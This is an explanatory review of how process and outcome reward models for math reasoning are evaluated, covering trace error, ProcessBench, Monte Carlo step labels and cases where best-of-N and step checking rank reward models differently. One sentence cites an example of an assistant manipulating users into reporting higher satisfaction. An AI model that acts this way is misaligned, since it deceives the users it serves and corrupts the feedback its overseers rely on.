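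At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, it chose an answer by majority voting and returned a random solution with that answer. With a reward model, it chose the answer by weighted best-of-N, then returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Choosing among solutions with the same answer can't affect final-answer error, but it can lower trace error. Plain best-of-N was about one point worse than weighted best-of-N on final answers.

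The last column of the table gives the share of problems with a right answer and sound reasoning, calculated as (1 − final-answer error) × (1 − trace error). The range runs from the share of solutions that both annotators marked as flawed to the share that at least one did. All figures are percentages.

| Policy model | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
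| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 | 68.8 |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Vote | 20.2 | 12.1 | 4.6–19.6 | 70.1 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 | 73.1 |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 | 81.5 |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 | 82.9 |
| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 | 0.5–6.9 | 82.6 |
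| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 | 2.6–8.4 | 81.5 |
| SFT + ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 | 0.0–6.8 | 84.3 |
| SFT + PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 | 0.5–7.1 | 83.8 |

The first two systems have nearly the same final-answer error rate, but the one trained only on final answers makes reasoning errors almost twice as often. Adding an ORM improves both systems. Their final-answer error rates are then 1.8 points apart, but the trace error rate is 12.4% for the system trained only on final answers and 4.4% for the other. If only sound solutions count as correct, the gap between the two systems grows to about 8 points.

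The difference also affects how well the reward model's scores identify problems the system should decline to answer. When systems could decline the 30% of problems on which the selected solution scored lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the SFT model but only threefold for the few-shot model with final-answer RL. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the scores are a more reliable guide to correctness when the reasoning is sound, though they say this needs more investigation.

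### How firm the numbers are

In the study's main result, the SFT model with ORM-RL and ORM selection reduced final-answer error from 16.8%, the best earlier figure, to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

The 14.0% is a doubtful baseline. It probably comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which examined 50 solutions with right answers by Google's LaMDA model. A table caption gives the number of imperfect solutions as seven, or 14%, but the text itemizes only six. Most of these had minor flaws, such as an incomplete equation, and only one reached its answer through incorrect reasoning. If only that solution counted as an error, the earlier trace error would be 2%, lower than DeepMind's. Comparisons within the DeepMind study are safer because the same group of annotators applied the same definition.

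Even there, the annotators often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but because most solutions were sound, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.34. On the training data, where many solutions had wrong answers and a clear-cut mistake, it was 0.915 for finding the first wrong step. The researchers also print five randomly chosen trace errors and note that one is a correct solution that an annotator marked down for a blank line.

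The few-shot model with final-answer RL does worse than the SFT model at both ends of the range. On the averaged figures, the gap is a little over two standard errors with voting and almost three with an ORM. The gap falls to just over one standard error in each case when only errors that both annotators marked are counted. The study gives fairly good evidence that models with similar final-answer scores can differ in their reasoning, but much weaker evidence about how large the difference is.

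### An ORM that checks steps

Selecting with an ORM instead of voting reduced the SFT model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. This is surprising because the ORM learned only from final answers, and trace error covers only solutions with correct final answers. An ORM that scored only the answer would not favor the solutions with sound reasoning among them.

Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the solution will end in the right answer, and their PRM to predict whether all the steps so far are right. If a six-step solution goes wrong at step four and ends in a wrong answer, the ORM's training label is "incorrect" at all six steps, while the PRM's is "correct" for the first three steps and "incorrect" for the last three. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only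 77% of the time.

Some of this difference is expected, because an ORM scoring the first step can't predict a mistake in the fourth. It will often predict success while the steps are still sound, which matches the step labels. The last step is a better test, because the two kinds of label differ there only for solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The ORM's predictions still matched the step labels more often, so it must have rejected more than half of these solutions, even though its training labels counted them as correct. However, a set of 162 solutions probably contains few of them.

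Uesato and colleagues explain this by suggesting that checking the steps is an easier way to predict whether the answer is correct. To judge the final answer without relying on the steps, the ORM would have to solve the problem itself.

Selecting with a PRM gave only slightly lower error rates than selecting with an ORM, 14.1% against 14.8% for final answers and 3.5% against 4.4% for reasoning. This is only weak evidence that step labels add little, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and then learned from only 1,560 labeled solutions. Lightman and colleagues, who later found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, had about 75,000.

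### Why this may fail on harder problems

Final-answer labels can teach an ORM to check steps only if wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. Suppose a policy model writes 100 solutions with right answers. If 5 contain faulty reasoning, the label "correct" still describes the reasoning in the other 95. If 40 do, the ORM is trained on 40 examples of faulty reasoning labeled "correct", and detecting those faults no longer helps it much to predict the labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that their finding may not carry over to domains where wrong steps often lead to right answers. Later work found that right answers reached through flawed reasoning were more common on harder mathematics problems.

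The few-shot model with final-answer RL more often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so its ORM, which was trained on that model's own samples, had noisier labels. This ORM cut trace error by 37%, compared with 61% for the SFT model's ORM. Noisier labels may explain the smaller reduction, but the two ORMs also started from different weights, and the few-shot model may have offered fewer sound solutions to choose from.

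The format of a question, as well as its difficulty, affects how often incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* notes that this is much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions than on free-response questions. Outside mathematics, bad conduct may even improve the measured outcome. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction.

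DeepMind also tested six systems on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, without training them further. All six had final-answer error between 63% and 68%, and selecting with a reward model barely helped. The study didn't report trace error for these problems, so it doesn't show whether the ORM's preference for sound steps carried over to them.

### The price of grading each selected solution

A tester using best-of-N can grade the reasoning as well as the final answer, by setting c(y) to 1 only if the selected solution's final answer is right and every step is sound. Solutions with wrong answers fail automatically, so on 500 problems with a best-of-N accuracy of 78.2%, graders would have to read only the 391 solutions with correct answers.

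Graders would also have to read new solutions whenever a different reward model, or a different N, selected them. Detecting small differences would take far more reading. Separating trace error rates of 4.4% and 3.5% by two standard errors would require about 3,700 independently sampled solutions from each system, and GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems. Harder mathematics also requires more expensive graders. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, 48 experts with graduate training spent more than 1,000 hours grading.

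Language models can grade more cheaply than people. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with human scores at 0.96 on basic olympiad proofs and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averages can agree well even when many individual grades are wrong, because the errors partly cancel. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that, on single proofs, the best model judge in one large comparison was right 85.4% of the time, against 90.4% for a human baseline. Models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs, which is a reason not to have the policy model grade its own work.

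Automatic grading is harder when errors are rare. Suppose the true trace error is 4%, and a grader catches 80% of flawed solutions but also flags 5% of sound ones. It will flag 3.2% + 4.8% = 8% of the solutions, twice the true rate, and most of its flags will be false. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, also found that in solutions with correct answers, three in four of the best reward model's flags were false. Of the 178 steps that were wrong in such solutions, 175 were calculation slips, so the measured rate also depends on whether the grading rules count slips as errors.

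### Later use of the second measure

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, use essentially the same ratio as trace error, which they call the false positive rate. They had people check solutions selected from up to 256 candidates, on problems from MATH and two harder sets. Accuracy generally rose with N whether or not correct answers with flawed reasoning were counted, but the gap between the two accuracy figures persisted. For the one policy model they tested on all three sets, the false positive rate rose with problem difficulty.

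Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between pass@N and best-of-N was smaller when only sound solutions counted. Some of the improvement that a perfect selector appears to offer therefore comes from flawed solutions with right answers. But they used a single ORM to select among whole solutions, so their results can't show whether counting only sound solutions would change a ranking of reward models. Their rates also aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's, because their annotators counted skipped reasoning as a flaw and could ignore minor errors.

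Research on proofs has gone further, since a proof often has no final answer to check. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human judgments of more than 5,000 proofs by language models and found that best-of-n selection greatly improved proof quality. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used expert grades from 0 to 7 to compare several ways of choosing among 16 proofs. The proofs chosen by a simple right-or-wrong model grader averaged 2.48 points, compared with 4.14 for the paper's own grader and 4.62 for selection by the experts' grades. The paper's grader had a marking scheme and reference solutions, which a reward model usually lacks when it selects answers to new problems.

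Trace error has not become a routine measure for problems with checkable answers. Lightman and colleagues graded only final answers in 2023, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still reported ordinary best-of-N accuracy in September 2026. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* pairs best-of-N with a separate step-level test, in which a reward model must find the first wrong step in solutions that people have already labeled. A likely reason for this choice is that the same labels can be reused for every new reward model, while measuring trace error requires someone to read each new set of selected solutions.

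## How often a correct answer rests on a wrong step: ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first error, if any. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that every step is right. About half of the solutions end in the right answer, so the experts' marks also show how often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning.

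### Collecting the solutions and labels

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which consist mostly of competition and olympiad problems. Twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. For each of the two olympiad sets, the researchers left out the weaker models and used eight policy models. Models divide their text into steps very differently, so a Qwen model redivided every solution into steps of a more even size.

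The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam. They saw a reference solution to each problem because they hesitated over olympiad problems without one. They had to find the first step with any of four kinds of error: a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification that the solution needs in order to be valid.

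Three annotators labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three people had picked the same step or three had found no error. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because five people still couldn't produce three matching labels. They also discarded the solutions, under 1%, in which the annotators found no error but the final answer was wrong.

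Annotators disagreed more often about flawed solutions than about sound ones. In Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the solutions eventually labeled correct, but on only 47.8% of those labeled as having an error. This must be partly because people who agree that a solution is wrong can still disagree about where it first goes wrong.

The labels stop at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps should count as correct. If a step computes x = 2 when x should be 3, the following steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong value.

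### One solution and its label

One of the MATH problems asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct reasoned as follows, with steps numbered from zero as in the dataset:

- Step 0: The cosine has a period of 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: By symmetry, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: The cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

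The label is 2 because step 2 loses a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Step 3 is true on its own, but the solution already contains the error and ends in a wrong answer instead of 152. A solution without errors gets the label −1.

Checking the final answer would have caught this mistake too. But if the problem had asked for the square of cos 568°, the same false identity would have led to the right value, since squaring removes the sign. A best-of-N test would then have counted the solution as a success, while the ProcessBench label would still have been 2.

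### The F1 score

For each of the four problem sets, Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies. The first, a, is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the labeled step. The second, b, is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The overall score is the average of the four F1 scores.

The harmonic mean is low whenever one of the two accuracies is low. A model that accepts every solution has b = 100% and a = 0, which gives an F1 score of 0. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct accepted 96.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors. Its F1 score is 31.7, whereas an ordinary average would be 57.7.

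A model can fail on a flawed solution by missing the error or by flagging a correct step before it. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science that uses the same kind of F1 score, counts these failures separately. PRMs missed the error much more often than prompted language models did, while the language models more often flagged a step too early.

Unlike best-of-N, ProcessBench requires a yes-or-no verdict on every step. For PRMs that give numerical scores, the researchers chose the cutoff with the best F1 score on GSM8K and used it for the other sets. A bad cutoff could make a good PRM look poor, so they also tried the best cutoff for each set. This raised the F1 score of Skywork-PRM-7B, a public PRM, only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

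### How many correct answers were flawed

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a correct final answer | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, with a wrong step | 7 | 94 | 161 | 259 |
| Share | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues found that solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step more often when the problems are harder, and they believe they were the first to show this. The pattern held for every policy model, and none was much worse than the others.

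A simple calculation shows why one would expect this. Suppose a policy model reasons soundly with probability q and then always gets the right answer. When it reasons badly, it still gets the right answer with probability u. The share of its correct answers that are flawed is

(1 − q)u / (q + (1 − q)u).

With u = 0.1, the share is 2% when q = 0.8, 9% when q = 0.5 and 47% when q = 0.1. A flawed solution is equally likely to reach the correct answer in all three cases, but sound solutions become rarer as q falls. The share therefore depends on the policy model as well as the problems, and a stronger model should have a lower share on the same problems.

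The ProcessBench percentages describe a particular mixture of policy models, not language models in general. The researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers and avoided drawing too many solutions from the strongest or weakest models. The percentages are also shares of correct answers, not of all answers. If a policy model solved 30% of the Omni-MATH problems, a share of 51.8% would mean that about 16% of all its solutions had a correct final answer but at least one wrong step.

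The discarded solutions add more uncertainty. If the 30% discard rate also applied to Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, the 500 in the dataset came from about 714. The true share of flawed solutions could be anywhere from 36%, if all the discarded solutions were sound, to 66%, if all were flawed. I would guess it is above 51.8%, since flawed solutions were harder to agree on, but the published statistics aren't enough to confirm this.

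ProcessBench can also count a missing justification as an error. A solution that spots a pattern in small cases and states the right formula without proof can therefore be marked as flawed even if everything it states is true. Such gaps are probably more common in olympiad problems than in grade-school arithmetic, but the dataset doesn't record error types, so we don't know how much of the 51.8% they account for. On GSM8K, where there is little to justify, the 3.5% is close to the trace error of DeepMind's better systems.

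### Two objections to best-of-N

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench partly because they were dissatisfied with best-of-N as a test of PRMs. They object that it doesn't examine a PRM's judgments of individual steps and that its reliability depends heavily on the policy model that writes the solutions.

ProcessBench's own data support the first objection, at least for hard problems. If half of the correct answers contain a wrong step, a best-of-N success is little evidence that the PRM detected sound reasoning. The objection is much weaker for GSM8K, where 96.5% of the correct answers had no wrong step.

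The second objection still applies in part to ProcessBench. Every PRM judges the same solutions, which come from twelve policy models, a more varied set than the one or three in most best-of-N tests. But all twelve are Qwen or Llama models, so a PRM that suits those families has an advantage. The solutions also stay the same as policy models improve.

Zheng and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning, a reward based only on final answers also rewards flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) presents evidence that this kind of training nevertheless improves reasoning. Training on final answers raised a stricter version of pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, for every K up to 1,024. The two findings are compatible because sound reasoning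 usually reaches the right answer more often than bad reasoning does, so training can favor it on balance while still rewarding some flawed solutions.

### Newer policy models

In their 2025 study of false positives, which are solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, Wang and colleagues found larger differences between policy models than Zheng and colleagues did. They checked the solutions that best-of-256 selected for 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. General-purpose Llama models had considerably higher false-positive rates than Qwen's mathematics models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which more often skipped reasoning or made logical errors. In one case, the Llama model gave the right answer without any intermediate calculation. The study didn't include models trained to reason at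 length before answering.

*The Open Proof Corpus* did include such models. Each model wrote full solutions to 112 problems with checkable answers from MathArena, a collection of recent competitions. Judges with olympiad experience then decided whether the proof was valid in each solution with a correct final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%. According to the paper, only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Between 30% and 40% of o3's correct answers therefore lacked a valid proof, depending on whether the 59.5% is a share of all its answers or only of its correct ones.

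Gemini's true rate may be even lower than its measured rate. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, so the paper estimates that each judge is wrong on about 5% of proofs. If judges reject 5% of valid proofs and accept 5% of invalid ones, a measured rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of about 3%. The same correction hardly changes o3's rate.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human judges with a panel of language models. Each panel member lists defects in a solution and rates their severity, and the panel then combines the lists. One model wrote 64 solutions to each problem from the 2026 AIME, 1,920 in all. The panel found at least one defect that it rated minor or worse in 877 of them (46%). This share includes solutions with both right and wrong answers, so it does not measure how often a solution with a correct answer has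 a defect.

That count depends on the panel's accuracy, and the researchers haven't validated the panel's severity ratings. They did test how well it locates wrong steps on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 human-labeled solutions to advanced competition problems. A panel of three copies of an open-weight model scored up to 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judging alone. Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the wrong steps.

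Model judges commonly miss errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors more often than frontier models, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but wrongly rejected proofs at nearly the same rate. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed argument and then approved it. Better prompts helped a great deal. With a set of 12, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B detected all but 3 of 140 reasoning errors.

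Human grading of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 suggests that strong models usually reason soundly when they get a competition problem right, so the 51.8% figure from 2024 shouldn't be applied to them without a new measurement. But o3's results show that a high final-answer score doesn't guarantee a low rate of flawed solutions.

### Best-of-N on graded proofs

If people grade whole proofs, best-of-N no longer gives credit for lucky answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested this with eight proofs per problem, all written by o4-mini. The same model also selected the best proof, in one of four ways:

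- it judged each proof right or wrong and took any that it judged right;
- it scored each proof from 0 to 7 and took the highest;
- it compared proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament;
- it compared proofs in pairs over several rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and took the one with the highest rating.

The paper reports that standard selection raised accuracy from 26% to 36%, and ranking by pairwise comparison raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems for which people had graded all eight proofs, the first two methods stopped improving after five candidates, while both tournaments continued to improve. The tournaments led by about 10 points, which is only six problems, although every method chose from the same proofs, which reduces the noise. An ordinary reward model scores each solution separately, so it is closer to the 0-to-7 method.

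Ma and colleagues got a different result. Their grader also scores proofs one at a time from 0 to 7, yet it selected better proofs than a knockout tournament did. This is probably because the grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. o3's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.96 points with both and 1.68 points with neither. Without them, the errors were mostly scores that were too high. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 overrated proofs the most, by an average of 2.58 points.

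### ProcessBench scores since 2024

The table shows F1 scores from 2024 to 2026. GPT-4o and o1-mini are general language models that the researchers prompted to find the first error, and the other models are reward models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
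| TCRM 8B | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

In 2024, most public PRMs did badly, especially on the olympiad sets. The best PRM in the original test was one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. Skywork-PRM-7B has a base model from the same Qwen2.5-Math series but scored 14 points lower, so the base model doesn't explain the whole difference. Zheng and colleagues blame the poor results on automatic step labels like those of Math-Shepherd, which mark a wrong step as good if the continuation still reaches the right answer.

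ProcessBench also describes QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, as competitive with GPT-4o. QwQ's average of 71.5 came from a majority vote over eight attempts, whereas GPT-4o had only one. In a single attempt with greedy decoding, QwQ averaged 49.1, below GPT-4o's 61.9.

Reward models trained only on outcomes still score far below those trained with step labels. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained TCRM, a reward model whose score at every token predicts its score for the finished solution. For the ProcessBench test, he trained it on the mathematics data that Yuan and colleagues had used for their implicit PRMs. TCRM averaged 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the DPO version of the implicit PRM and 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained with step labels and has nine times as many parameters.

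GenPRM and GPRM write out an analysis before they judge a step, and their scores barely fall on the olympiad sets. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also give the reward model the steps after the one it is judging and its own earlier verdicts. They found that adding the later steps reduced the share of cases in which the model placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute the improvement largely to detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

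GPRM-14B leads GenPRM-7B by 1.5 points. If the solutions are independent, GPRM-14B's average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Both models are also weak on the easiest problems, those in GSM8K, where GPRM-14B located 62.3% of the errors, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o and 88.9% for o1-mini.

The o1-mini score dates from 2024 and is still the highest in the ProcessBench comparison that Zhang and colleagues published. The comparison includes no newer proprietary model, so it doesn't show how well current frontier models would do. *Reasoning Jury* left ProcessBench out because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks. In other subjects, recent models still have difficulty finding the first error. GPT-5.5, in its slower setting, had F1 scores between 40.7 and 80.1 across the parts of *LSR-Ben*.

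## When best-of-N and step checking rank reward models in opposite order: the Qwen study of 2025

A month after ProcessBench appeared, members of the same Qwen team at Alibaba published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained PRMs on step labels from different sources and tested each one with both ProcessBench and best-of-N. For three of these PRMs, the best-of-8 ranking was the exact reverse of the ProcessBench ranking. The best-of-8 differences were small, however, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

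### Monte Carlo labels

Developers who can't afford human step labels usually use Monte Carlo estimation, the automatic method from *Math-Shepherd*, in which a language model completes the solution several times from each step. Zhang and colleagues used this method too, with eight completions per step. They compared hard labels, which mark a step as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer, with soft labels, which give the share of completions that do.

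If each continuation succeeds with probability c, the step gets a good hard label with probability 1 − (1 − c)^8. Suppose a step contains an error that the model corrects one time in ten. Then c = 0.1, and the wrong step gets a good label 57% of the time. A sound step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it correctly only one time in ten also has c = 0.1, so it gets a bad label 43% of the time. The method treats the two steps identically because it estimates the chance of future success. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this chance a value model, and distinguish it from a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct.

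Both kinds of labeling error are common. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, applied Monte Carlo estimation to the solutions in ProcessBench, where human labels show the true first error. They found a noise ratio of 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations and 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from problems that the continuing model seldom solved. Labels that placed it too late arose when the model corrected the first error but failed after later ones. For the Qwen model, these late labels were concentrated in problems it usually solved.

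Requiring more than one successful continuation did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold catches more wrong steps but also rejects more sound steps on hard problems.

### Three kinds of labels, two rankings

In the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GaoKao 2023, College Math and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Each PRM scored a solution by multiplying its step scores. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven benchmarks beside the average F1 score on ProcessBench.

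| Training labels | Labeled solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows are in opposite order on the two tests. The Math-Shepherd PRM doesn't fit this pattern because it came last on both.

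The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo data led the one trained on human labels by only 1.0 point in best-of-8, but trailed it by 16.4 points on ProcessBench. Most of the best-of-8 lead came from Minerva Math, where the gap was 4.8 points; the average lead on the other six benchmarks was 0.4 points. If we treat the seven benchmarks as a random sample, the 1.0-point lead has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the four PRMs matched majority voting, which averaged 66.2%.

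The human labels in PRM800K also cover only MATH problems, whereas Qwen's data came from about 500,000 questions. Narrower training data could explain a weak result on Minerva Math, which includes university science. The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge avoids this problem because both PRMs learned from the same solutions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked each step directly. The PRM trained on its labels scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench and 0.6 points lower in best-of-8 than the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. This is cleaner evidence that the tests can disagree, but the best-of-8 difference is again small and comes mostly from Minerva Math.

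The ProcessBench results also differ by difficulty. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo data had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2, but on the harder OlympiadBench it scored 19.4 against 50.7. There it located 12.7% of the errors and accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, as one would expect if sound steps in hard problems were often labeled as wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data failed in the opposite way, accepting 93.8% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors.

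Rejecting sound solutions does less damage in best-of-N, because a PRM that gives low scores to every solution to a hard problem can still rank the best one first. The same PRM does badly on ProcessBench, which applies a fixed cutoff to the scores. Poorly calibrated scores may therefore explain part of the disagreement, although Zheng and colleagues found that better cutoffs helped Skywork-PRM-7B only a little.

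Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the first error. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the data. The resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge's labels, and the best-of-8 results barely changed. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better afterward. A soft label below 1 on a fully correct step blurs the distinction that the PRM is supposed to learn, and the researchers suspect that noise had hidden this effect before filtering.

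### Two 72-billion-parameter reward models

The gap between the tests is wider for a larger pair of models. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an ORM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered data.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, 7B policy model | Best-of-8, 72B policy model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.9 | 70.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 70.7 | 78.3 |

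Judged only by best-of-8 results, the PRM and the ORM look about equally good. The PRM's small lead with the 7B policy model comes from Minerva Math and MMLU, and the ORM is ahead on four of the other five benchmarks. With the 72B policy model, the ORM leads by 0.1 points overall.

The order reverses again with 64 candidates from the 7B policy model, on a partly different set of benchmarks. The ORM averaged 60.5% and the PRM 59.2%. The ORM's lead depends heavily on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where its choices were right on 11 and the PRM's on seven. On MATH-500, the PRM led by 5.8 points.

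The ORM's low F1 score on ProcessBench doesn't prove that it ignores the reasoning in a complete solution, because it was trained to score finished solutions and the researchers gave it unfinished ones, cut off after each step. It still had a higher F1 score than several public PRMs, which fits DeepMind's earlier finding that an ORM can learn to check steps.

### How a perfect step checker can lose

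Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N can penalize a good PRM for giving low scores to solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps.

Suppose that 10% of a policy model's solutions to a problem are sound, 20% are flawed but have the right answer, and 70% have the wrong answer. It writes eight solutions. An ideal answer checker always recognizes right answers but can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. It fails only if all eight answers are wrong, so its accuracy is

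1 − 0.7^8 = 94.2%.

An ideal step checker always recognizes sound solutions but treats all the others as equally bad. It finds a sound solution with probability 1 − 0.9^8 = 57.0%. Otherwise it picks at random among flawed and wrong solutions, and 2 in 9 of these have the right answer. Its accuracy is

0.570 + 0.430 × 2/9 = 66.5%.

The step checker scores almost 28 points lower than the answer checker on final answers. If only sound solutions count as successes, the step checker scores higher, at 57.0% to the answer checker's 31.4%. The answer checker's rate is low because it picks at random among the right answers, a third of which are sound.

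The calculation assumes that the eight solutions are independent, that both checkers are perfect at their own task and that they break ties at random. With shares s for sound solutions and w for wrong ones, the answer checker's lead on final answers is

w × [(1 − s)^(N−1) − w^(N−1)].

The lead is large only if sound solutions are rare and flawed correct ones are fairly common, as the following mixtures show for N = 8:

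| Sound / flawed but correct / wrong | Right answers: answer checker | Right answers: step checker | Sound selections: answer checker | Sound selections: step checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 94.2% | 66.5% | 31.4% | 57.0% |
| 30 / 20 / 50 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 59.8% | 94.2% |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |

On problems that the policy model often solves with sound reasoning, best-of-N gives both checkers nearly the same score, even though the step checker chooses better solutions.

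The step checker's losses in the first row also depend on its random choice when there is no sound solution. Its best-of-N score falls when it prefers a wrong answer to a flawed solution with a correct answer, but not when it prefers a sound solution to that flawed one, because both count as successes. A checker that ranked sound solutions first, flawed solutions with correct answers second and wrong answers last would score 94.2% on final answers and 57.0% on sound selections. Checking steps and checking answers are therefore compatible in principle, though training a PRM only to find errors does not directly teach it to rank unsound solutions by their answers.

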